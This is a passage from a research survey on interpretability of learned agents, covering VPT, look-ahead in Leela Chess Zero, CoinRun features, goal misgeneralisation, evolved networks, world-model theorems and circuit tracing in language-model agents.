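An intervention's effects on single actions and on whole episodes can differ widely, as they do in VPT, an agent that plays Minecraft. In *Mining the Diamond Miner*, Joseph, Zholus and colleagues (2023) found an attention head that encodes the attack action, which the agent uses to chop trees and mine. Ablating the head clearly changed the attack logits but barely affected the agent's performance. One possible reason is that VPT acts 20 times a second, so it can make up for a missed swing almost immediately. Another is that the change in the logits was rarely enough to alter the action.

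Jucys and colleagues found some support for the second explanation. They recorded 15 seconds in which VPT attacked a villager in brown clothes standing under leaves, having mistaken the villager for a tree. For each of the 300 frames, they zeroed the 8,192 outputs of VPT's attention heads one at a time, about 2.5 million ablations in all. The most influential outputs in the first layer belonged to the same head. But no ablation had a noticeable effect when the probability of attacking was close to 0% or 100%.

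This could be an artifact of the measurement scale. Lowering a logit by 2 reduces a probability of 50% to 12%, but a probability of 99.99% only to 99.93%. Jucys and colleagues reject this explanation because they saw nearly the same pattern with the logarithm of the probability. Their argument works for probabilities near zero, where a change of 2 in the logit changes the logarithm by about 2. Near 100%, however, the logarithm changes almost as little as the probability. The ablations may therefore have had a real effect on confident attacks that neither measure could detect, and the logit difference would have been a better choice.

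The researchers also tried a simple safeguard, allowing VPT to attack only when its confidence was at least 99%. In a preliminary trial, the safeguard kept VPT from attacking the villager, and VPT made a wooden pickaxe, but it then got stuck trying to dig through grass.

Erasing VPT's memory before each step had a much larger effect than any single-output ablation. The agent barely managed to chop one log and could not craft anything. It clearly depends on its memory, but zeroing one output at a time can't reveal which heads supply that memory if several carry the same information. Jucys and colleagues did not ablate the connections between heads, but they suggest this as a promising next step.

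## When an agent contains an algorithm, does that algorithm decide its actions?

When researchers edited the Sokoban agents' plans, the agents changed course, so the plans helped determine their actions. But a plan can exist inside a network and affect its output while something else determines the action. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero is a well-studied example. Given a position, its neural network assigns a probability to each legal move and estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss. In normal play, a search program uses these outputs to explore possible continuations. The studies below mostly examine the network alone, which chooses a move in a single pass and still plays far better than most amateurs.

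### Evidence that the network looks ahead

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the network chooses moves by computing future ones or by applying rules of thumb to the current position. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. It scores a move using only the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands, so a researcher looking for a future move in the activations knows which squares to check first.

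In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The rook's move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move. A network that looks ahead should use information stored at h4 to choose the knight move, although the knight never goes there.

The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from the website Lichess, each with a single winning move and a known best line of play. They removed puzzles that a much smaller chess network could solve, because rules of thumb might be enough for those. Of the rest, they kept only puzzles where the opponent's reply was fairly obvious and Leela found every move in the winning line, which left about 22,500.

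They used the small network again to choose corrupted positions. For each puzzle, they generated a few hundred variants by adding a pawn, removing one or moving another piece. They kept the variants in which Leela gave the original best move a probability below 10% but the small network's probability for that move hardly changed. Of these, they picked the one that changed the small network's output least. The corruption was therefore likely to affect whatever Leela could do that the small network could not.

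They then patched activations from the corrupted position into the clean run, one square and one layer at a time, and measured the change in the right move's log odds:

$$\text{log odds}=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle among the other squares, except the corrupted square and the one where the first move lands. Those effects averaged 0.55, enough to take 50% down to 37%.

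They also found an attention head, L12H12, that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Each head has 4,096 attention entries, one for every pair of squares. Setting only the entry linking these two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, while zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together had much less effect. Other heads attend along the lines on which a particular piece can move. When the third move was a rook move, for example, the researchers stopped the "rook heads" from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land. In puzzles with longer winning lines, this kind of intervention lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases.

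A probe predicted the third move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. Together with the interventions, this is good evidence that the network represents the third move and uses it to choose the first.

### What the choice of puzzles does to the claim

The filtering limits the claim to hard puzzles that Leela solves. Jenner and colleagues say they don't claim the network looks ahead in every position. Their selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece there. The effects were weaker in the other 17%, where zeroing L12H12's other entries had a larger effect than zeroing the look-ahead entry.

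Jenner and colleagues had a practical reason to leave out puzzles the network failed to solve. A failed puzzle has many wrong continuations, and they would not have known which to look for. But in every puzzle they kept, the look-ahead mechanism and the network's output favoured the same move. Such puzzles can show that the mechanism contributes to the choice, but not what happens when it conflicts with the rest of the network.

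Comparing Leela with the small network also cannot separate look-ahead from better pattern recognition, since Leela may recognise patterns that a network with 390,000 parameters cannot. A critical reply, *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, interprets the evidence differently and points to what chess players call calculation, playing out moves mentally and evaluating the resulting position. The experiment with the rook heads comes closest to showing this, because it blocks information about what the piece could do after it moves, but it doesn't show that the network builds the future position and evaluates it.

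### How far ahead, and along how many lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to longer lines. Patching showed clear effects for the fifth move in some puzzles and small ones for the seventh, which is the player's fourth turn. Patching the fifth move's square had a large effect when the opponent had just captured the piece that made the third move, but hardly any when the fifth move landed where the opponent had just moved. Head L12H12 mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, and another head did in the rest.

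Cruz also looked for puzzles in which Leela gave the first moves of two different lines a probability of at least 30% each. Only 609 of about four million puzzles met all the criteria. Patching the square of one line's third move often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move. We would expect this if the network compares the two lines, but the groups of puzzles were small (36 to 111 each). Cruz concedes that these methods cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

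In one of these results, L12H12 kept carrying information back along the best line even in puzzles where Leela chose a different move, so Leela's look-ahead may not always determine its action.

### Reading a move from the middle of the network

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2026) studied that gap with the logit lens, which feeds a middle layer's activations to the part of the network that normally produces the final output. The result is the move the network would choose if it stopped at that layer.

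In most current transformers, this is simple because each layer only adds to the residual stream. Leela also normalises the stream after every attention or MLP block:

$$h\leftarrow\text{Norm}\big(\alpha h+\text{Block}(h)\big)$$

Here $h$ is the stream and $\alpha$ is a fixed number. To read layer $\ell$, the researchers set the output of every later block to zero but kept the later normalisation steps, without their constant offsets. They then passed all 64 squares to the output stage. The lens is therefore a form of zero ablation and shares its weakness, which is that later parts may receive signals they never normally get.

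The readouts seem meaningful, because those from later layers play better chess. In a tournament among them, the readout from the input alone was rated 351, the one from the second-to-last layer 1,670, and the full network 2,268.

### Puzzles that the network solves and then forgets

The lens also revealed puzzles in which the right move ranked first at an earlier layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using essentially the same filters as the earlier study, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. They also required the network to find the rest of the winning line after being given the first move.

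In one example, the right move was a rook sacrifice. Its probability was 88% at layer 10 and 61% at the second-to-last layer, but only 12% in the output. The network instead chose a rook move that gave up no material. Yet when the researchers ran it on the position after each move, it estimated a 97.9% chance of winning after the sacrifice and 0.8% after its own choice. Overall, 87% of forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead.

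With 15 earlier readouts per puzzle, some would give the right move by chance, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's square again had an unusually large effect. Zeroing the look-ahead entry in L12H12 lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, as before. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

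This shows that look-ahead works in forgotten puzzles as a group, but not that it produced the right move in each one. The researchers took 2,068 puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the right move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. Cutting the L12H12 entry removed the right move from first place in 29.9% of the puzzles, and also cutting a similar entry in a second head raised this to 44.4%. Cutting other strongly attended entries in the two heads did so in only 7.5%. The first two figures are lower bounds because the information may also travel by other routes, but rules of thumb could explain some of the remaining cases.

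The network's estimate of its winning chances also complicates the claim that it had solved these puzzles. Before the first move, it estimated an average win probability of 21.6% in forgotten puzzles and 63.0% in solved ones. Sandmann and colleagues explain that this estimate reflects the moves the network is likely to play, which would make it low whenever the network is about to play a wrong move.

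### What overrides the right move?

In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last layer's attention block. Because the lens works by ablation, zeroing only the final MLP block would make the network choose correctly in those puzzles. But the last layer also helps in other puzzles, since without it the network finds the right move in only 76.7% of the puzzles it normally solves.

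Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers prefer safe moves, which are usually sensible but wrong when a sacrifice wins. To measure this, they used scores from an older version of the chess engine Stockfish for features such as king safety and threats. For a feature $c$, they calculated how much a layer's preferred moves would change its score:

$$\Delta c_\ell=\sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m)-c(s)\big]$$

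Here $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that the readout of layer $\ell$ assigns to move $m$, $s$ is the current position, and $s_m$ is the position after the move. In ordinary games, later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

Next, they steered the network against its preference for reducing the opponent's threats by adding a fixed vector to the second-to-last layer's activations at every square. They calculated the vector from ordinary positions, as the direction that most changes this preference. The steering recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

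Without steering, the agent fails every forgotten puzzle, so steering could not make the result on this set any worse. A general set of 10,000 puzzles is a fairer test. With steering, the agent solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved, raising its success rate from 88.6% to about 92.4%. Steering with random vectors helped much less.

Steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that *no* layer had solved, so it does more than remove an override. It may partly work by making the network more aggressive, which helps in puzzles because the answer is often a capture, check or sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues tested this and found that features more closely tied to such moves tended to steer better, but the feature for the opponent's threats worked better than that tendency predicted. They also tried steering towards attacks on the opponent's king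 as early as layer 2. In the forgotten puzzles that this recovered, about three quarters of the gain in the right move's log odds appeared only in the final layer. That fits a weakened override better than improved look-ahead. They haven't shown how the network computes its preference for safety.

The training objective does not explain the failures. Leela's network learns to imitate the results of a search, so the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles with the original training settings. The search gave the right move an average weight of 93.1%. Training on these positions would therefore have pushed the network towards the right move.

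Forgotten puzzles also appear in other Leela networks, although the causal experiments used only one network. Sandmann and colleagues cite similar reports in language models, where false examples in a prompt can override a correct answer that is readable from the middle layers.

### Active or decisive?

A mechanism is active if changing it changes the network's output at all, and decisive if changing it changes the action. Suppose that look-ahead and the rest of the network each add to the right move's lead over its closest rival:

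| Position | From look-ahead | From the rest | Total lead | Lead without look-ahead | Does look-ahead decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | −1 | +1 | −1 | Yes |
| B | +2 | +1 | +3 | +1 | No, the rest is enough |
| C | +2 | −3 | −1 | −3 | No, the rest overrides it |

Removing look-ahead lowers the lead by 2 in all three positions, so look-ahead is equally active in each, but removing it changes the move only in A. Forgotten puzzles resemble C. In one with a forced checkmate in two turns, cutting the L12H12 entry lowered the right move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. This is a large change in log odds, but the network plays the wrong move either way.

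Effects on log odds therefore don't measure how often look-ahead decides the move, even in solved puzzles. In Sandmann and colleagues' set of solved puzzles, the median probability of the right move was 79.5%. A drop of 1.88 in log odds would lower that to 37%, which could still be higher than the probability of any other move. To test this directly, researchers could count how often the intervention changes the chosen move.

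The answer also depends on what counts as the agent. When Sandmann and colleagues gave the full engine a search budget of eight positions, it found the right first move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles, rising to 92.0% with 128 positions and 99.1% with 2,048. The late preference for safety that decides the network's move in these puzzles therefore rarely decides the engine's move when the engine has time to search.

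### Would a complete circuit have included the override?

Sandmann and colleagues conclude that circuit discovery alone is not enough to predict behaviour. A defender of the method could reply that Jenner and colleagues had found only part of a circuit, and that a complete one would have included whatever overrides look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues never claimed to have a full explanation, and they did not test whether the parts they found could choose moves without the rest of the network. A circuit without the last MLP block would often play the right move in forgotten puzzles where the full network doesn't, so an ordinary faithfulness test would reveal the omission.

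But the test would expose it only if the test included forgotten puzzles, which the original selection removed. In solved puzzles, the last layer usually helps, raising the right move's median probability from 46.9% to 79.5%. A complete circuit for those puzzles would probably include the last MLP block, and an analyst could reasonably describe the block as strengthening the move that look-ahead favours. The circuit would contain the right parts, but predictions based on that description would be wrong for many sacrifices.

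The move depends on which of the two mechanisms is stronger in a given position, so listing them both is not enough. An analyst who understood the conflict should be able to measure the two signals in new puzzles and predict which puzzles the network will forget.

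## Which features of an agent's training make its circuits recoverable?

Researchers' findings about Leela depended on which puzzles they kept. Even before researchers select puzzles, training affects what they can find, because it determines which situations an agent has to tell apart. If an agent never had to distinguish two situations, an analyst may find nothing inside it that distinguishes them.

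### More levels, more readable features

The diversity hypothesis, which came from a 2020 analysis of a CoinRun agent, is that a network develops interpretable features if, and only if, its training situations vary enough at the relevant level of abstraction. The reasoning for "only if" is that a network can memorise a small set of situations, and memorised features have no general meaning. The "if" holds only loosely, because a feature also has to be useful for the task.

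The agent was a convolutional network without memory. It took a single image and output action probabilities and a value, which estimated how likely the agent was to reach the coin. The researchers used integrated gradients, the technique behind EAP-IG, to measure how much each activation in a middle layer contributed to the value. They then condensed the layer's channels into a few features and checked which on-screen objects appeared where each feature was strongest. Some features responded to coins, buzzsaws or enemies moving left.

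They tested two of these labels by editing the weights that read from the layer. If a feature has direction $v$, multiplying those weights by

$$P=I-\frac{vv^\top}{\|v\|^2}$$

makes the rest of the network ignore whatever lies along $v$. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each agent failed, by cause.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
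|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with buzzsaws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Each edit mainly damaged the ability it was aimed at. (Enemies can turn round, which probably explains the 0.97.) But the first edit caused only 39% as many extra buzzsaw failures as making the buzzsaws invisible did. The feature is therefore a cause of the agent's behaviour, but the network must also detect buzzsaws in some other way.

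To test the hypothesis itself, the researchers trained two agents on each of seven numbers of levels. Two of them then rated eight features per agent without being told the number of levels. They judged whether a feature kept to the same kind of object and whether its contribution to the value made sense. These are the averages:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
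|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Every agent completed more than 99% of its own training levels, so the difference did not show up in training performance. The ratings were noisy. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher accepted 52.5% of the features and the other 8.75%. The raters could also sometimes guess how many levels an agent had been trained on. They stopped once the trend seemed clear, and they called the hypothesis highly unproven.

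Human ratings of features are also only indirect evidence about circuits. A more direct test would be to search for a circuit at each number of training levels, then compare the size of the faithful circuits and how well they predict behaviour on new levels.

Other evidence is mixed. The same researchers retrained the agent with randomly generated graphics, but images optimised to activate its features still looked like clouds of colour. They suspected that the game requires so little vision that extra visual variety doesn't matter. The Heist agent described earlier trained in randomly generated mazes, yet the same channels responded to all four objects. Its training may have lacked the relevant kind of variety, since the keys always came in the same order. But the hypothesis is hard to refute if every failure can be blamed afterwards on some missing kind of variety.

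### Two goals that fit the same training levels

Even 100,000 CoinRun levels have one thing in common, which is that the coin is at the end. Suppose that an agent's tendency to go right depends on two components:

$$y=\alpha P+(1-\alpha)Q$$

The agent has two detectors, one for the coin and one for the wall beside it, and on every training level both output the same position. Call one of them $P$. Replacing $P$ alone with its value from another moment reveals $\alpha$, the weight the agent gives to $P$. It doesn't reveal whether $P$ is the coin detector or the wall detector, because $P$ would have the same values either way.

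A version of this problem arose in the 2020 analysis, where some features contributed to the value with an unexpected sign. If the value should rise by 2% at the end of a level, the network could add 1% each for the coin and the wall, or add 3% for one and subtract 1% for the other. Both fit the training levels equally well.

Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general cause. Two settings of a network's weights can both score well in training but behave differently elsewhere, and which one training finds depends on the network's built-in tendencies and on chance. The examples below come from these two studies, and the reward was correct in all of them.

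| Agent | What went together in training | Environment that separates them | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin, wall, right-hand end | Coin moved, or wall made passable | Ignored the coin and ran through the wall |
| First maze | Cheese and top-right corner | Cheese placed at random | Went to the corner |
| Second maze | Yellow colour and line shape | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
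| Keys and chests | Collecting keys and opening chests | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected every key before opening the last chest |
| Apples and shields | Monsters and a need for shields | Longer games in which the monsters are gone | Kept collecting shields |
| Coloured spheres | A partner's route and the right order | A partner that takes a wrong order | Followed the partner despite penalties |

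The test with a passable wall showed that the CoinRun agent was just going right, not heading for the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. But the part of the network that estimates value gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Tracing only the value estimate, as the 2020 analysis mostly did, could therefore lead an analyst to describe a goal that the agent's actions don't follow.

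A separating environment must also leave the agent competent. When Shah and colleagues turned the sphere agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. We can't tell from that failure whether the agent was following its partner or seeking the right order.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the correlation in training is imperfect. In the game with apples and shields, apples earned a reward and shields never did, so the information needed to learn the right goal was available. But an agent trained on 25-step games almost always had monsters around, so collecting shields was useful. In 200-step games, it collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step games. An agent trained on 100-step games, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step games.

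A few exceptions in training can change what an agent learns. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. In the first maze, however, the agent kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear across a fairly large area. Neither study looked for circuits inside the networks. Shah and colleagues' definition of a misgeneralised goal doesn't require the network to represent that goal, so an agent that behaves as if it has the wrong goal may have no "goal circuit" to find.

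### Evolved agents with known wiring

Researchers can check a method against the actual wiring in small artificial agents. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2020), in *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, evolved networks of 16 on-off neurons joined by two-input logic gates for two tasks, detecting the direction of motion and locating the source of a sound. Of 100 evolved populations per task, 98 produced a perfect motion detector and 71 a perfect sound locator.

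Transfer entropy is a way of inferring connections from recordings, without intervening. It measures how much neuron $X$'s current state reduces uncertainty about neuron $Y$'s next state, once $Y$'s own current state is known:

$$TE_{X\to Y}=H(Y_{t+1}\mid Y_t)-H(Y_{t+1}\mid Y_t,X_t)$$

Here $H$ is uncertainty in bits. The measure fails completely on exclusive or. If $Z=X\oplus Y$ and both inputs are random, knowing one input does not reduce the uncertainty about $Z$, so each input scores 0, although together they determine $Z$'s full 1 bit. For an AND gate, the two scores sum to 0.62 of the output's 0.81 bits.

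Tehrani-Saleh and Adami used the essential gates, those each network could not do without, to estimate an average error of 1.33 bits per motion detector and 2.39 bits per sound locator. Sound locators had more essential gates, which explains part of the difference, but their error per gate was also higher (0.34 bits, against 0.25 for motion detectors). The logic a task requires therefore affects how well this method can work.

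They also computed transfer entropy from recordings of the networks at work and treated any score above zero as a connection:

| Task | Real connections found | False alarm rate | Correct detections per network | False alarms per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 73.1% | 7.7% | 6.8 | 19.0 |
| Sound | 78.7% | 18.5% | 10.1 | 45.1 |

Only about 26% of the connections reported for motion detectors were real, and 18% for sound locators. The false alarm rates still look modest because most of the 256 possible connections don't exist. The difference between tasks is harder to interpret here than in the gate-based estimate because each motion detector supplied 64 snapshots of its activity and each sound locator only 20, and shorter recordings produce more accidental correlations. The standard of comparison was also an approximation, which the researchers derived from the wiring and the logic.

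Intervening solves part of the problem, since flipping one input of an exclusive-or gate always flips its output. But the output rises in half the cases and falls in the other half, so an analyst who averages the signed changes, as many patching studies do with the logit difference, would again get zero.

Interventions can mislead in other ways. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) found this in a 19-neuron network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. An evolutionary algorithm had chosen both its wiring and its weights. The network played weakly, with an average score of 337, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person.

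Cutting the connection from neuron 0 to itself did more damage than any other single lesion, yet removing neuron 0 entirely, which also removes that connection, had little effect. Neuron 0 represents "no action". An input neuron excites it, and the self-connection inhibits it. When only the self-connection is cut, neuron 0 wins the competition between actions and the agent freezes. Removing the whole neuron also removes the excitation, so the inhibition is no longer needed.

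Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore lesioned many combinations of parts and calculated Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. A part's value is the average change in score when it joins the parts already present, over all the orders in which one could add them. A simplified version of the circuit shows the difference. Let the score be 1 if the agent plays and 0 if it freezes:

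| Connections present | Score |
|---|---|
| Excitation and self-connection | 1 |
| Only self-connection | 1 |
| Only excitation | 0 |
| Neither | 1 |

Cutting one connection at a time gives the self-connection an effect of 1 and the excitation an effect of 0. The Shapley value averages a connection's effect over both orders of adding the two connections. Adding the self-connection changes nothing if it comes first and raises the score by 1 if it comes second, so its value is 0.5. Adding the excitation lowers the score by 1 if it comes first and changes nothing if it comes second, so its value is −0.5. In the real network, the Shapley analysis used 1,000 sampled orders, ranked neuron 0 first and gave the excitation a large negative value.

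Combined lesions exposed an interaction that single lesions had missed. However, a Shapley value is an average over networks that are mostly badly damaged, so it doesn't measure what a part does in the intact network. Fakhar and Hilgetag say that it shows which parts to examine but not what they compute. They found the mechanism by examining the activity of the few neurons it singled out. A follow-up, *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, 2024), extended the method to contributions that change over time.

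Evolution produced both of the networks with known wiring, but most agents learn by gradient descent, so the results may not carry over to them. The title of a study of recurrent networks reports a difference between the two methods: *Neuroevolution gives rise to more focused information transfer compared to backpropagation*.

### What a capable agent must contain

The evidence so far comes from particular agents, but several theorems concern what any agent must have learned if it performs well enough on varied tasks.

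Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that still makes good decisions after a wide range of known changes to its environment. They prove that, for almost all decision problems of the kind they study, someone who knows the agent's choices under those changes can reconstruct which variables in the environment affect which others. The reconstruction is exact if the agent is optimal and approximate if it is nearly optimal. The CoinRun agent that ignored a moved coin lacks this robustness, so the theorem does not apply to it. The proof covers only decisions that don't alter the environment, such as diagnosing a patient from symptoms, though Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend further.

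The successor theorem, by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, covers agents that act over many steps. Let $P$ be the probability that an action in one state leads to a particular next state. If an agent can pursue any goal made of up to $n$ successive sub-goals, with a success rate at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, then its choices determine an estimate $\hat P$ with

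$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P=0.5$ and $\delta=0.1$, the largest possible error falls from 0.75 when $n$ is 2, which is too large to be useful, to 0.075 when $n$ is 101. An agent that cares only about the immediate next state need not have learned the probabilities at all.

The proof uses the agent's choices between bets. Suppose a robot's push moves a box 70% of the time. To win, the robot must either start with action L and then succeed at most $k$ times in ten pushes, or start with action R and succeed more than $k$ times. The chance of at most six successes is 35%, and of at most seven, 62%. The best robot therefore starts with R for every $k$ up to 6 and with L from 7 onwards, and the point where it switches reveals the 70% success rate.

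The theorem guarantees that the agent encodes information about the environment, but not that it does so in a compact circuit. The robot could store its answers to these bets as a list of seven Rs and four Ls. The list as a whole encodes the 0.7, but no single entry does, and erasing one entry affects only one answer. Because the theorem uses only the agent's choices, it applies equally to this list and to a network that calculates the probability in one place. Richens and colleagues state that they prove a world model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan.

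*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the earlier result to agents that choose partly at random and cannot see the full state of their environment. In the proof, the agent needs knowledge only for its first choice. After that, moving at random works as well as any other strategy because there is no time limit. The mechanism that lets the agent navigate skilfully therefore need not be the one that holds the world model. The result also depends on goals that refer to the true state. If goals refer only to what the agent observes, an agent that sees nothing useful can be optimal without knowing the environment.

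*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires an agent to perform well only on average over a set of tasks. Betting on the less likely outcome lowers the agent's success rate more when there is a clear favourite. At odds of 80 to 20, an agent that does so a fifth of the time loses 15% of the achievable success rate, while at 55 to 45 an agent that chooses at random loses only 9%. To perform well on average, an agent must therefore learn the distinctions that clearly matter to its tasks, and keep them in memory under partial observation. It does not have to learn distinctions that the tasks never test, such as the one between a coin and the end of a level.

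Nayebi also derives a kind of modularity for tasks that fall into separate blocks. This is the closest any of these theorems comes to predicting a circuit, but the modularity is in the agent's information, and separate pieces of information can still share neurons.

### Tested factors and conjectures

Most of these studies changed the training or the task and then measured behaviour, ratings or information. They usually did not test whether the same changes make circuits easier to recover.

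| Feature of training | Tested or proved | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of levels | People found more features interpretable in CoinRun | Faithful circuits become smaller or more stable |
| Broken correlations | Agents more often pursued the intended goal | The circuit for that goal becomes easier to find |
| Memory demands | Memory must keep the distinctions that tasks clearly test | A few components hold that memory |
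| Partial observation | Agents with general enough goals still encode a model | Their circuits are harder, or easier, to recover |
| Reward design | A correct reward did not prevent wrong goals | Different rewards would produce clearer circuits |
| Task difficulty | Errors in transfer entropy differed between two tasks | Difficulty caused the difference |

Langosco and colleagues suggest that their agent may have learned to collect keys because keys turn up more often than the rewarded event, opening a chest, but they did not test this by varying the reward. Locating sounds took more essential gates than detecting motion (7.1 against 5.2 on average), but difficulty may not explain the difference, because the two tasks also differed in their inputs, outputs and typical logic.

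CoinRun offers a simple way to test the conjecture about memory. The 2020 agent could manage without memory partly because the game shows the agent's current speed in a corner of the screen. Researchers could train two copies of a recurrent agent, one with that display and one without, and compare the smallest faithful circuits for timing a jump.

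## Can circuits be traced in language-model agents that act over many steps?

The CoinRun agent turns one image into one action in a single pass through a small network. A language-model agent may write hundreds of tokens of reasoning before it acts, and each token requires a separate pass. It then calls a tool, such as a web browser, and the tool's output becomes part of the prompt for the next step.

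Part of the causal chain therefore runs through text the model writes. An early layer might affect the action only by making the model write "the goal is to the left", which later passes take as input. Another part runs through the tool, outside the network, where there are no activations to patch. The inputs are also long and varied, so analysts can't produce them from 15 templates as Wang and colleagues did for IOI. It's often unclear how to corrupt these inputs, because a web page with dozens of links and a history of earlier actions has no obvious single detail to change, like a name in a short sentence.

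In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) identify two assumptions that successful circuit discovery relies on and that agents can violate. Localizability means that a few components and input positions within one step explain the behaviour, and are the same ones across examples. Stationarity means that the baseline for comparison stays fixed. An agent's prompt grows and its surroundings change after every action, so the same patch applied at two steps may test different computations.

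### 456 patches that changed nothing

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of a goal both in an agent's behaviour and inside its network. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. It received the whole grid as text, with one token per cell, and moved towards a goal square one action at a time. Its moves were optimal 97% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 79% of the time on 15-by-15 grids. When a grid contained a key but no door, so the key had no use, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs.

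The researchers trained probes on activations from just before and just after the model's reasoning. Accuracy at identifying the contents of a cell fell from 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it, while accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%, where guessing would give 25%. They suggest that reasoning shifts the model from representing the map to choosing an action. However, the reasoning often states the chosen move, so the later probe's accuracy at predicting moves may partly reflect what the model has just written.

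On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map the probe decoded, which could mean that the agent was pursuing its goal with a faulty map. But between 61% and 87% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, depending on grid size, were right on the real grid, so the model evidently has information about the grid that the probe did not decode.

To test for causal effects, the researchers made pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal. They kept only pairs where the two grids shared no optimal move and the model chose an optimal move in both. They then copied activations from the run on one grid into the run on the other at four sites: all the grid tokens, only the changed cells, the boundary before the reasoning, and the boundary after it.

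Patching layer 7, 15 or 23 alone did not change the action in any of 456 runs. Patching all layers at once changed it every time, but only when applied at the grid tokens or at the token just before the action. In a control where both grids called for the same move, the action stayed the same in all 144 runs, so patching did not simply disrupt the model.

Arghal and colleagues conclude that no single tested layer holds the decision and that the information is probably spread across layers. The results support the first claim better than the second, because the all-layer patches were almost bound to work. Replacing every layer's activations at every grid token gives the rest of the model the same information it would have received from the other grid. Replacing them at the last token before the action also replaces the final state, from which the model computes its answer. Both patches would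 work whether the decision was spread across layers or concentrated in one, such as layer 11.

Some of the single-layer patches may also have been unable to change the action. GPT-OSS-20B has 24 layers, so if they were numbered from 0, layer 23 is the last. The model doesn't use the last layer's output at one token when it processes later tokens, so a patch there could change the action only at the position that produces it.

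The four sites did not include the reasoning text, although it's an obvious place to look. The same study notes that reasoning models have usually settled on an answer by the time they finish writing. A confident answer can also hide weak effects, as may have happened in VPT. The study doesn't report logit differences, so the patched layers could affect the logits without determining the answer.

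A better search would patch each layer one at a time, then bands of neighbouring layers, and measure the logit difference. It would also replace the words that name the move in the reasoning and leave the grid unchanged. If the action changed to match the new words, the analyst would know to look for two circuits, one that writes the decision and one that reads it.

### Agents that invent buttons

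Aghzal and colleagues studied a more realistic failure. They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on live websites, with up to ten interactions per task, and gave it a list of the possible actions on each page. Over 300 episodes, 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were not on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of the car dealer CarMax, the model tried to type into a search box that was not on the list instead of clicking the available "Shop" link.

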